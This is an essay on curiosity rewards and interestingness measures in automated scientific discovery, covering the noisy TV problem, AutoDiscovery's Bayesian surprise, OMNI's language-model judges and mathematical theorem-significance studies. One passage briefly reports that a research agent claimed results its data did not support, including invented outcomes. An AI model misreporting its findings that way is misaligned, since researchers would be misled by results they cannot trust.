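Some things remain unpredictable however long the agent studies them. Suppose it watches a fair coin and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. The reward for watching anything else disappears once the agent learns to predict it, but the reward for watching the coin stays the same, so the agent ends up watching the coin. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an agent that stares at a screen of static. In the glue laboratory, the agent would get the most reward from a gauge with a loose wire, because it could never learn to predict the readings.

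### Learning progress and compression progress

Schmidhuber fixed this by rewarding the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, so the agent looks for things it is getting better at predicting. The following example compares the two rewards, using made-up errors for three things the agent might watch.

| What the agent watches | Error at first | Error later | Later reward for error | Reward for progress |
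|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock it already understands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The effect of humidity on glue | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The coin now pays nothing. Humidity pays until the agent has learned what it can about it, and then the agent moves on.

Compression progress is a broader version of the same idea. The agent stores everything it has observed and tries to describe it in as few bits as possible. Its reward is the number of bits it saves when it finds a better description. Suppose it has 1,000 strength readings that take 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits in all. It then finds a rule that links strength to humidity. The rule takes 200 bits, and correcting its errors takes 3 bits per reading, so the new description takes 3,200 bits and the reward is 6,800. Random readings would still take 10,000 bits however long the agent studied them, and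 finding the humidity rule again would save nothing.

Rewarding learning progress instead of prediction error is sound in principle, but it does not always work better in practice. Progress is harder to measure than error because it is the difference between two uncertain estimates. WorldLLM describes a system in which a language model writes hypotheses about its environment and revises them. Rewarding prediction error worked best in that system, and rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

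The measure also leaves out value, because a pattern can be easy to learn and have no value. The serial numbers on the tins of hardener may go up in sevens, and the cleaner may come early on alternate Thursdays. Both facts let the agent compress its records, and a program that invents its own tasks can keep finding such facts indefinitely. The OMNI system addresses this problem by asking a language model which learnable tasks are interesting.

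The reward for compression depends on what somebody decided to record. A defender of compression could argue that important laws get the larger reward in the end, because they shorten far more of the record than trivia do. In an archive mostly about glue, a law that covers every glue does save more bits than the cleaner's timetable, but the timetable may save more if a camera records the corridor all day.

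### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation changes an observer's beliefs. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair learns nothing about it from one more toss, so the toss has no Bayesian surprise. *AutoDiscovery* uses a language model as the observer. The program receives a dataset but no research question, and language models propose a hypothesis and an experiment, write and run the code, and review the result. One hypothesis they proposed was that neighbouring river basins in South America have more similar rates of fish evolution than distant ones.

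The program measures the surprise in four steps:

1. It asks the language model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the yes answers.
2. It tests the hypothesis on the data.
3. It shows the model the result and asks *n* more times.
4. It turns the answers into a belief before the test (the prior) and a belief after it (the posterior), and measures how far apart they are.

Each belief is a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1. Here the number is how likely the data are to support the hypothesis. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) and becomes narrower as *a* and *b* grow. The program starts from the flat curve Beta(1, 1), then adds 1 to *a* for each yes and 1 to *b* for each no. The posterior includes the answers from both rounds.

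Suppose *n* is 10, and the model says yes 8 times before the test and once after it. The prior is Beta(1 + 8, 1 + 2) = Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The posterior is Beta(9 + 1, 3 + 9) = Beta(10, 12), with a mean of about 0.45. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = ∫ posterior(θ) × ln [posterior(θ) ÷ prior(θ)] dθ

This is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two curves, weighted by the posterior. It is 0 when the curves are identical. In the example it is about 2.43 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about 3.5 bits.

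The divergence must be large, and the mean must also cross 0.5, or start or finish exactly there, so that the model's leaning changes. Running the same calculation on other answers shows some odd effects of this second condition.

| Yes before, of 10 | Yes after, of 10 | Mean before | Mean after | KL in nats | Counts as a surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.43 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Yes |
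| 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 4.71 | No |

The model gives ten answers in each round. If it says yes every time in the first round, the rule counts a surprise only if it never says yes in the second, so even a drop from ten yeses to one doesn't count. The rule is therefore least sensitive where the model was most confident, although most people would call the reversal of a confident belief a surprise.

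The posterior includes the earlier answers because the language model's answers after seeing new evidence may not reflect its prior belief. In an example from AutoDiscovery, the model gave a belief of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. When it was then shown 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. Pooling the two rounds of answers gave 0.74.

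The team revised the method in February 2026. The model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because with only two options, a model that moderately favours yes may answer yes almost every time. The search now uses the change in the mean instead of the KL divergence, and its reward grows with the size of that change.

### How the search chooses what to test

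AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. To extend a branch, a language model reads the experiments along it and proposes another. The program decides where to extend the tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, which gives each branch a score:

score = surprises ÷ visits + C × √(2 ln(parent's visits) ÷ visits)

The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises per visit. The second favours branches that the program has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its weight. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 20 visits. A branch with 4 surprises in 10 visits scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17, and a branch with no surprises in 2 visits scores 0 + 1.73 = 1.73, so the program tries the less-visited branch next. In the original version, each surprise counts as 1, whatever its KL divergence.

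Using the language model GPT-4o, the team ran the program on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than rival searches that used the same measure of surprise but chose their next hypothesis differently, and it came first on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, a simple greedy search that always extended the most surprising branch did just as well. The tree search's advantage therefore seems to depend on which model proposes the hypotheses.

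Surprises were also fairly easy to find. The team wrote a conventional program that ran standard statistical tests on up to a million subsets of the data in under ten minutes. After a language model removed duplicates, an average of 109 surprises remained, though the analyses were shallow.

### What the human study found

To see whether people shared the model's surprise, the team ran the search with four rewards. One was Bayesian surprise, and for the other three the program asked the language model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's or doctorate in a technical subject then rated more than 500 of the hypotheses, with three people rating each one.

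| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked about usefulness | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column strongly supports the method, since measuring whether a model's answers changed worked far better than asking it whether something was surprising. The 67 percent still warrants some caution. The survey asked people what they believed about each hypothesis, so a human surprise is presumably a belief that the data contradicted rather than a reaction anyone reported. The median participant also spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

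The other two columns barely vary. *AutoDiscovery* concludes that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search, but the surprising hypotheses may also have been no more valuable than the rest. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but neither supports treating surprise as a sign of value. Either the ratings mean too little to be evidence of value, or they show that a large increase in surprise brought no increase in usefulness.

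### Whether surprise is a sign of value

*AutoDiscovery* justifies its reward by citing a 2023 study by Shi and Evans, which found that papers with surprising combinations of content and context tend to have more impact. That is encouraging, but an unusual combination of topics in a published paper is not the same as a change in a language model's belief about a correlation.

Important results can also be unsurprising. In *Revealing What Was Missed*, Paulson, Stanton and Reitz describe using AutoDiscovery on public data about melanoma and breast cancer. It reproduced well-established findings, such as more frequent BRAF gene mutations among younger melanoma patients, and marked them as clinically important but not surprising. Paulson and colleagues were right to find this reassuring, since a tool that rated textbook oncology as surprising would be of little use. But a search rewarded only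 for surprise would have received no reward for confirming these facts, which inform current treatment.

The best case for surprise comes from the same collaboration. Invasive lobular carcinoma makes up roughly 15 percent of breast cancers diagnosed in the United States, and researchers had regarded it as "immune cold", meaning unlikely to respond to immunotherapy. *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer* (Majumder, Linak and colleagues) reports that AutoDiscovery found signs of stronger immune activity than researchers had expected. Ai2 (2026), which develops the tool, reports that researchers confirmed the finding in a separate set of patients and then in laboratory analysis of tumour samples. It is not yet known whether such patients benefit from immunotherapy.

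We cannot tell from one success how many surprises are worth following. In The AI Economy's *Ai2's AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data*, Bodhisattwa Majumder, who helped create AutoDiscovery, said that surprising "means it's worth looking at", and that perhaps one or two of the surprising hypotheses would merit a paper. In the terms used here, he treats surprise as a measure of interestingness and leaves scientists to judge value.

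Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), who built a rival system, report a less favourable comparison in *StatefulDiscovery*. They ran several systems on 40 tasks and had a language model score each claim for evidence and value. Of AutoDiscovery's 387 claims, 9.3 percent scored well on both, compared with 12.3 percent of 381 claims from a plain coding agent told only to analyse the data and report. AutoDiscovery's claims had a slightly higher average value but weaker evidence. Two human annotators rated a sample of the claims, and their scores were mostly within one point of the model's on a five-point scale. But each system could run code only 40 times per task, which gives a tree search little chance to learn which branches are productive. I take the result to show that surprise did not beat a much simpler method with so few runs, not that it is useless.

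### Whether the model is only surprised by its own ignorance

A model that had never learned that damp air weakens glue would rate that textbook fact as highly surprising. *AutoDiscovery* states that its aim is to extend the model's own knowledge, and it calls the model's surprise only a proxy for novelty to people. About a third of the findings the model rated as surprising did not surprise the annotators.

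Annotators who rated themselves highly familiar with the data and its field were surprised almost as often as the least familiar, at 62 percent against 64 percent. If ignorance explained most of the surprises, the gap should have been much larger, so this is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. However, the annotators rated their own familiarity, and someone who knows a field in general may not know what specialists have published about one dataset.

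AutoDiscovery also prompted the model for its prior belief without showing it what earlier experiments had found. If the search had discovered that damp air weakens one epoxy, it could count the same effect in a second epoxy as a new surprise, and again in a third. In a follow-up from the same group, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before prompting it for its prior. Surprises fell by about 37 percent, from 85 to 53 per run of 200 hypotheses. This is a net figure, because the earlier findings removed more than half of the original surprises but also created some new ones.

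Agarwal and colleagues also asked experts in each field, who judged that earlier findings largely implied 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (29.5 percent) and 8 of 32 in social science (25 percent). The samples are small, but they support the same conclusion, that a substantial share of the surprises repeated earlier findings in another form.

The obvious remedy, rewarding only what remains surprising after the model has been shown the earlier findings, made almost no difference on its own to how many such surprises the search found. Changing which hypotheses the program tested did help. The program skipped those whose answer the earlier findings already suggested, gave priority to those unlike anything it had tested, and removed near-duplicates. Together these changes raised the number of lasting surprises by about 31 percent.

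A search with better memory can still be misled by chance. If 500 false hypotheses were each tested with a 5 percent false-positive rate, about 25 would pass by luck. A well-informed model would have rated these hypotheses unlikely, so the false positives are the results most likely to register as surprises. AutoDiscovery's surprises more often went the other way, from belief to disbelief, but small samples can cause those too. One of its analyses of Alzheimer's disease used data from 80 donors, few enough to miss a real effect. Testing a surprise on fresh data, as the breast cancer researchers did, guards against both errors.

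The model's belief can also change because it has misread the result. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, examined failed runs by a simple research agent tasked with discovering altered laws of physics. The most common fault was making claims that the agent's own data did not support, including misreading or inventing outcomes. Under a reward for surprise, a misreading that reverses the model's belief scores as highly as a discovery. Yu and colleagues write that "belief change alone is not necessarily progress", and their system checks each hypothesis against all the evidence so far before it updates its beliefs.

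## Language models as judges of what is interesting

A result can be surprising, or help a program compress its records, and still be trivial. Most people recognise trivial results at once, but hand-written formulas for interestingness repeatedly fail to exclude them. Since 2023, some researchers have prompted a language model to judge whether a result is interesting instead of writing a formula.

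### The argument for a model judge

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach in *OMNI*. The team includes both inventors of novelty search.

1. People can recognise what is interesting without being able to define it.
2. Their writing records many of these judgements, because people write about what interests them and complain about what bores them.
3. A model trained on a huge amount of this writing learns the pattern behind the judgements.
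4. The model can apply that pattern to candidates nobody has written about.
5. So the model can serve as a search's evaluator, and nobody has to write the standard down.

Few people would dispute step 1, which Zhang and colleagues support with Potter Stewart's remark, "I know it when I see it." Picbreeder's users had already supplied an unwritten standard, but they could look at only 15 images at a time, whereas a model can rate thousands of candidates without tiring. Steps 2 to 4 are doubtful. They concern what the writing records, whether a model learns it, and whether what it learns carries over to new things.

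### How OMNI works

OMNI chooses practice tasks for an agent in a simulated world. The agent learns by trial and error and receives a reward when it completes a task. There are far more tasks than it could ever practise, so the program has to choose among them:

1. It gives each task a weight based on learning progress, meaning how much the agent's success rate has changed recently.
2. It takes the unlabelled task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting.
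3. It shows the language model all the tasks labelled interesting so far, as things the agent can already do, and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison.
4. It labels those tasks boring and returns to step 2 until every task has a label.
5. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, then rescales all the weights into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose making a stone pickaxe has a weight of 0.5, and so does each of nine tasks from "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood". Without labels from the model, the pickaxe would get 10 percent of the practice. If the model labels the nine wood tasks boring, their weights fall to 0.0005 each, and the pickaxe gets 99 percent.

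### The Crafter test

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI on Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. They chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 as boring, each of which repeated an interesting task a set number of times, such as "collect 7 wood". They also added 1,023 tasks that they treated as too hard for the agent to complete. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, judged which tasks were interesting. The table gives medians over ten runs and counts a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time.

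| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Learning progress and model judge | 14 | 82 | 78% |

The judge clearly helped. The agent even seems to have learned more of the boring tasks when it practised them less, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect seven pieces.

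The test is much weaker evidence that GPT-3 had learned human taste. The experimenters had decided which tasks were boring, and their prompt included three worked examples that marked repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting. GPT-3 only had to apply the same rule to other repeats, and a programmer could have written that rule in a line of code. GPT-3 also did about as well as a judge that Zhang and colleagues built by hand, which gave full weight to the 15 chosen tasks and a weight of 0.001 to everything else. Crafter is simple enough that they could write such a list, though they reasonably point out that nobody could write one for a more complicated world.

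A further test is somewhat better evidence because it added 105 combined tasks that the examples in the main prompt do not cover, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. In these shorter runs, the agent learned 11 interesting tasks with the judge and 9 without it.

Another variation gave the same task several names, such as "collect wood" and "gather wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, which would be right for a human player. But this agent had no knowledge of language and had to learn each command separately. When Zhang and colleagues added that fact to the prompt, the agent learned 393 tasks instead of 307, about the same as with a hand-made judge. A model trained on human writing may judge what is worth learning for a human, which isn't always what is useful for the search.

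In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed tasks without any examples to follow, and the agent learned 13 of them. The agent learned 2 tasks when the program added random tasks and used learning progress, and none when the program sampled tasks at random. But most of the random tasks were too hard for the agent. One might combine breaking an egg with slicing bread and moving a potato to the sink. The comparison therefore mainly shows that GPT-4 could propose feasible tasks.

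### OMNI-EPIC

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) presents a system with no fixed list of tasks. One language model describes a new task in words, and another writes the code for it, including the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. The system can therefore set any task that its physics simulator can represent. In one run, a simulated robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too.

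The program first prompts a model for an interesting new task, giving it similar tasks that the robot has learned or failed to learn. A second model then compares the proposal with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and judges whether it is interesting. If not, the program discards it. The program finds similar tasks by turning each task's description and code into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The second check is useful because the first model receives only part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues add that models are often better at evaluating a solution than at producing one.

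The second model's prompt says that a task is interesting if it meets any one of five conditions:

- it is new compared with the old tasks
- it is creative or surprising
- it is fun to watch
- it is not too easy for the robot
- people would consider it useful

The judge's standard for what is interesting is partly a written specification, and it is easy to satisfy. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot trained on 22 tasks and learned 16 of them. The judge rejected only one proposal, either because the proposals were good or because the judge was lenient.

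Faldor and colleagues also report 72.7 percent agreement between 50 human participants and the code that detects success. The participants watched videos of the robot and said whether it had completed its task. They did not rate how interesting the tasks were.

The evidence about interest is indirect. When Faldor and colleagues removed both the request for interesting tasks and the second check, the system produced less varied tasks. Variety is useful, but varied tasks can still be dull. They also counted the tasks that were new, solved and interesting, and the full system scored best. But a language model decided which tasks were interesting, so this measure cannot reveal a fault that the judge shares with the model in the system.

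### Taste or reputation

Some evidence suggests that models pick up ordinary human preferences. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to compare pairs of images, then training a ranking model on the results. On everyday images, this ranking model estimated interest better than earlier models, without needing new ratings from people.

Scientific findings are a harder case, because famous results dominate the written record. Gangloff notes that it is unclear whether a language model judges a mathematical result on its merits or recalls which results became known. A current model would probably rate Spencer Silver's adhesive, a weak glue that peels off cleanly, as interesting. But its training data covers Post-it notes, which use it, so the rating doesn't show how a model trained in 1968 would have judged the glue.

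Training text also reflects past neglect. Before 1900, hardly anyone had written that Mendel's paper on inheritance was important, so the text available in 1890 would have given a model little evidence that it was. To separate taste from reputation, researchers could train a model only on text from before a certain date, then ask it to rate papers from the next few years, including some that people ignored at first and valued later. If it rated those papers above others that stayed forgotten, its ratings would reflect more than reputation.

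A completely new candidate has no reputation to bias a language model's judgement. The model could still favour candidates that merely resemble famous ones, such as a glue recipe written in the style of a celebrated paper.

A model's judgement of what is interesting also depends on whose taste it learns. Gangloff reports that mathematicians largely share a sense of what is interesting, though the weight given to each criterion varies between mathematical practices and individual authors, but not between subfields. The shared standard supports step 3, because a model can learn it from everyone's writing at once. But such a model may miss unusual finds that at first appeal only to one person with an odd problem. Arthur Fry, for example, was interested in weak glue because he wanted a bookmark, and a model of the average 3M engineer's taste might not have picked it out.

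### Whether past taste can value something new

The most direct objection to step 4 is that a judge trained on past preferences can apply only those preferences. Some findings are valuable only because of a preference that people formed later. The training data cannot contain that preference, so the judge will rate such a finding highly only by luck.

This is correct, but it doesn't apply to the many new things that satisfy old wants. Nobody in 1968 was asking for sticky notes, but people had surely complained about bookmarks that fell out and tape that tore the page. A model trained on their writing could in principle have connected those complaints with a glue that peels off cleanly. Much would depend on the prompt, because a model prompted only about gluing aeroplanes together would probably not mention bookmarks.

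Past experience forms human judges too, so a defender can also say that the objection would apply equally to them. But people's preferences keep changing as they use things, while a language model's learned standard stays the same until somebody retrains it. Office workers, for example, could find out what sticky notes were good for by sticking them to documents.

Faldor and colleagues suggest that a judge could generalise well beyond human data if its prompt included a growing archive of discoveries. They leave this for future research, but it is plausible because a language model's rating of a candidate, unlike a novelty score, can go up as the archive grows. For example, a model might rate a weak glue higher once the archive includes a finding that strong glue ruins paper.

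Zhang and colleagues propose retraining the judge on people's ratings of its choices. They expect any judge to develop faults once a search optimises for its approval, and see human feedback as a way to correct them. Feedback would also add new preferences, though only after people had formed them. But if people see only the candidates the judge accepts, their ratings can never correct it for rejecting something like Silver's glue. The designers would need to show them some rejected candidates too, perhaps a random sample.

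### Confidence about unfamiliar candidates

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that about 70 percent of the candidates it gives a 70 percent chance turn out well. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, argue that language models' assessments of their own proposals are unreliable, especially for candidates unlike anything in the data. In their system, a language model proposes candidates and a separate statistical model estimates their value. The statistical model learns only from measured results, and it gives both a prediction and an uncertainty. One of the scoring rules they use is:

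score = predicted result + k × uncertainty

The number *k* sets how much weight the search gives to uncertainty. If *k* is 1, a familiar glue with a predicted strength of 200 newtons and an uncertainty of 10 scores 210. An unfamiliar one with a prediction of 180 and an uncertainty of 50 scores 230, so the laboratory tests it first.

In one experiment, a coding agent repeatedly edited a program that trains a small language model for five minutes, trying to lower the model's prediction error from 1.007 bits per byte. The agent alone reduced the error to 0.977 after about 255 attempts. The full system reduced it to 0.934, an improvement 2.4 times as large. In a simulated search for drug molecules, the full system scored 62 percent higher than a language model alone on a combined measure of two goals.

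These results show that measurements improved the search, but they do not show how badly calibrated the language model was. The full system could also add new features to its search space, and it did worse when Yu, Song and colleagues removed that ability, so not all of the improvement came from the statistical model.

*A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares people's and language models' ratings of how interesting maths problems are. The models that agreed best with people about human-written problems were not reliably the ones that agreed best about problems written by language models. The study covered only about a dozen models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between the two kinds of agreement. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a judge chosen for its performance on familiar material will do equally well on the strange candidates that a search produces.

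Measured results can correct a badly calibrated judge only if somebody knows what to measure. Yu, Song and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of discovery leaves out cases where nobody can yet specify the objective. If the glue laboratory had trained their statistical model on pulling force, the model would have predicted, correctly and confidently, that Silver's adhesive was weak, and the search would have discarded it.

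### Interesting to whom

One response to these difficulties is to treat interest as depending on the observer as well as the finding. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of items and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel, meaning that something harder to predict always comes later, and learnable, meaning that seeing more of the output makes later items easier to predict.

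Suppose an observer tries to predict the strength of future glue recipes and makes these average errors:

| Recipes seen so far | Error on recipe 20 | Error on recipe 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 newtons | 60 newtons |
| 15 | 10 newtons | 40 newtons |

The errors grow from left to right, so the output is novel. They shrink from top to bottom, so it is also learnable. A full proof of open-endedness would require both patterns to continue indefinitely.

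Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but cannot learn from them, while a student of aerospace engineering can. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would find nothing new in them. The definition also excludes the noisy TV, which stops being novel once the observer learns that the static is random. If the TV keeps switching between unrelated random patterns, it stays novel, but the earlier patterns do not help predict the next one.

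In this definition, an observer is interested in whatever it chooses to predict. Someone who restores old books may care mainly about the residue a glue leaves, which doesn't interest someone who predicts only the glue's strength. A model judge therefore only has to stand in for the people the search is meant to serve, and doesn't have to be right about what is interesting in general. Hughes and colleagues call this role a proxy observer, and cite OMNI and OMNI-EPIC as early evidence that it can work.

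This is a good reply to anyone who demands a universal standard of interest, but it does not answer the objection about past taste. Hughes and colleagues require the observer's measure of error to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore what the system produced, invent something more impressive and credit the system with it. The requirement is sensible, but it rules out an observer who starts caring about residue because of a glue the system made, which is much how 3M's standard for adhesives changed.

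### Which grades of recognition a model judge could reach

A model judge can recognise new instances covered by a rule it has been given. In the Crafter test, the prompt contained the rule about repeats, and GPT-3 applied it to tasks that were not in the examples.

A language model could also reach the second grade, judging findings by a standard nobody has written down, which is the ability promised in the original argument. A program that learns from fitters' photographs to recognise a good joint already does this on a small scale, and a language model could in principle do it for research findings. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC are only weak evidence that models have done so, because their prompts included much of the standard and their experiments did not compare the models' judgements of interest with those of independent people. They also used models far weaker than today's, so their results don't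 show the limit of what current models can do.

Whether a model judge can reach the third grade, the changed standard, depends on what counts as the evaluator. If the evaluator is the trained model alone, its standard cannot change during the search. A saved copy given the same prompt and archive would return the same verdict, apart from random variation. If the evaluator includes the archive, its verdicts can change substantially. For example, if the archive shows that strong glue ruins paper, the model may begin to rate weak glue higher. This looks more like an old preference applied to new information than a changed standard, because people already disliked ruined paper.

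Retraining could change a model's standard for what is interesting. If the new training data are people's ratings, people have to change their minds before the standard can change. Retraining a model on its own ratings could change the standard even if people's views stayed the same, but its designers would need other evidence, such as whether anyone wants the results, to tell whether the standard had improved or only changed.

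## Model judges compared with hand-written criteria and with people

The OMNI experiments did not establish whether a model's judgements of what is interesting match those of independent people, but more recent studies have compared the two. Mathematics suits this comparison because mathematicians have extensively recorded which theorems they consider important, and a program can measure almost everything about a theorem and its proof.

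### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Gangloff used Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics that contains about 237,000 theorems written by hand. Three groups of people single out a small number of them:

- Contributors begin each file with a description of its contents, and these descriptions list 3,205 theorems as main results.
- Curators keep four lists of notable theorems, including one of 100 famous theorems and one of topics in an undergraduate course.
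- Comments in the code call 1,684 theorems by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

The three sets barely overlap, so each is a partly separate test of a criterion.

Gangloff's criterion combines 15 hand-written features that a program can compute once someone has proved the theorem. Some describe the statement, such as its length and how far it differs from earlier statements. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results it rests on, and how many areas of mathematics it draws on. A program learned a weight for each feature from theorems that people had or had not singled out, and Gangloff tested the weights on other files.

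The model judge, a 2024 language model called Qwen2.5-32B, rated each theorem from 0 to 9 for how significant working mathematicians would consider it. Gangloff replaced the theorems' names with a placeholder and did not train the judge on the three sets. Training on the task gave the features an advantage, but the judge had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical writing.

### How well each criterion ranks theorems

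Gangloff tested each criterion on pairs of theorems from the same area of mathematics, one that people had singled out and one that they had not. The criterion's score was the fraction of pairs in which it ranked the singled-out theorem higher. Suppose a criterion rates an area's two singled-out theorems 9 and 5, and its three other theorems 7, 4 and 2. The theorem rated 9 ranks above all three of the others, and the theorem rated 5 ranks above two of them, so the criterion is right on five of the six pairs and scores 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

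| Criterion | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

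No single feature did as well as the full set. The length of a proof fails on its own because a routine calculation can be very long and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

The features also scored higher than the judge on all three sets, but the comparison was unfair because the judge had been given only the statement. Gangloff therefore gave it the proof as well for about 24,000 theorems. The judge then scored 0.761 on main results (0.748 for the features), 0.820 on curated lists (0.775) and 0.794 on named theorems (0.812). The differences on main results and named theorems are small enough to be chance, so the judge has a clear lead only on the curated lists. Today's models are much stronger than Qwen2.5-32B, so these figures do not show how well a current judge would do.

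Adding a theorem's later use in other proofs to the features changed no score by more than 0.003. Whatever mathematicians respond to in a theorem is mostly visible once its proof is finished. This is encouraging for an automated search, which has to select results before anyone has used them.

The program learned a good approximation of a standard that mathematicians had applied in their choices but not written down, and its weights make part of that standard readable. A theorem scores higher if its proof is long for its statement, rests on a deep chain of results from several areas, and differs from what came before. With a reduced set of five features, the formula ranked famous theorems in a different library, Metamath, almost as well as weights fitted to that library. But it scored only 0.416, worse than guessing, on results that Metamath's comments name after something other than a person.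 Most of those are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which have names because people use them constantly.

### How much the judge owes to reputation

Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on curated lists to knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. The lead was about the same on the undergraduate list as on the landmark theorems, whereas it should have been larger on the landmarks if the judge were only remembering famous statements. This is not decisive, because undergraduate theorems appear in many textbooks and a model could remember those too. The difference between knowing the canon and remembering statements hardly matters for a search, since a new finding is in neither the canon nor the training text.

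A test on recent papers is more informative. Gangloff collected 1,418 mathematics papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the judge's release, and checked whether the judge could pick out the results the authors stated in their introductions. It scored 0.702, compared with 0.674 on papers from 2010 to 2018. If it had relied on memory, it should have done worse on the recent papers. Gangloff thinks both criteria improved because the copies of the recent papers were more complete. The prompt asked how significant each result was without giving any criteria, so this is better evidence than OMNI's that a model can apply a standard nobody has written down for it.

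It still tests only whether the judge agrees with the authors at the time of writing. Recognising a result whose importance the authors missed is harder.

### Whether past choices predict later ones

Gangloff ran two further tests that come closer to measuring unforeseen value. In one, a program fitted the features to Mathlib's curated lists as they stood on four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, then ranked the theorems not yet on them. The features scored between 0.80 and 0.85 at identifying the theorems that curators added later, and the judge scored between 0.85 and 0.89.

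Those scores are high, but most of the additions were classics that the curators had not yet listed, such as Roth's theorem from the 1950s. The test shows that both criteria can predict which established results curators will add to a list, but not that they can predict a change in what mathematicians value.

The other test used citations of specific results. Citing "Theorem 3.2" of an earlier paper means choosing that result over the others in it. Gangloff found 4,244 papers with both cited and uncited results, and tested whether the criteria ranked the cited results higher.

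| What the ranking used | Score |
|---|---|
| Features | 0.569 |
| Model judge | 0.591 |
| Features and judge together | 0.601 |
| The authors' own choices | 0.625 |

The authors' choices were whether to state the result in the introduction and whether to call it a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma. This crude guide to what the authors thought important predicted later citations better than the features and the judge combined. Adding the features and the judge raised the score by 0.025, so they contained some further information. Gangloff had to reconstruct how each paper numbered its results, and mistakes in doing so probably lowered all the scores.

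Neither test isolates results that readers ignored at first and valued later. Researchers could use the citation data for this by separating early citations from late ones.

### Whether being singled out measures interest

All of these scores use a mathematician's decision to single out a theorem as a sign that it is interesting. Gangloff assumes that people are more likely to single out a result the more interesting they find it, but gives several cases where this fails. Well-known authors get more citations for equally good work. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach. Many papers cite a dull technical lemma because their proofs need it.

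Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different labels. An author's fame influences names and citations, for example, but does not determine what the contributors to a Mathlib file list as its main results. A pattern that appears in all the labels is therefore unlikely to come from one distortion. A survey would produce a much smaller sample, and the mathematicians would be answering a question the researcher chose.

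This is a good defence of the labels as a measure of common taste, but it does not cover neglected work. A valuable theorem that nobody notices will be missing from the main results, the lists and the named theorems. A program trained on these labels will treat it as dull and may learn to reject similar theorems. More data of the same kind would not correct the error, because the new labels would also miss neglected theorems.

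### Definitions and close variants

The results are less encouraging for definitions than for theorems. Mathlib's contributors also list their main definitions, 2,735 out of about 43,000. On these the features scored 0.609 and the judge 0.549, only a little better than guessing, while later use scored 0.677. The features also added nothing to a program's prediction of later use when it was already given how much each definition was used in July 2024. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible.

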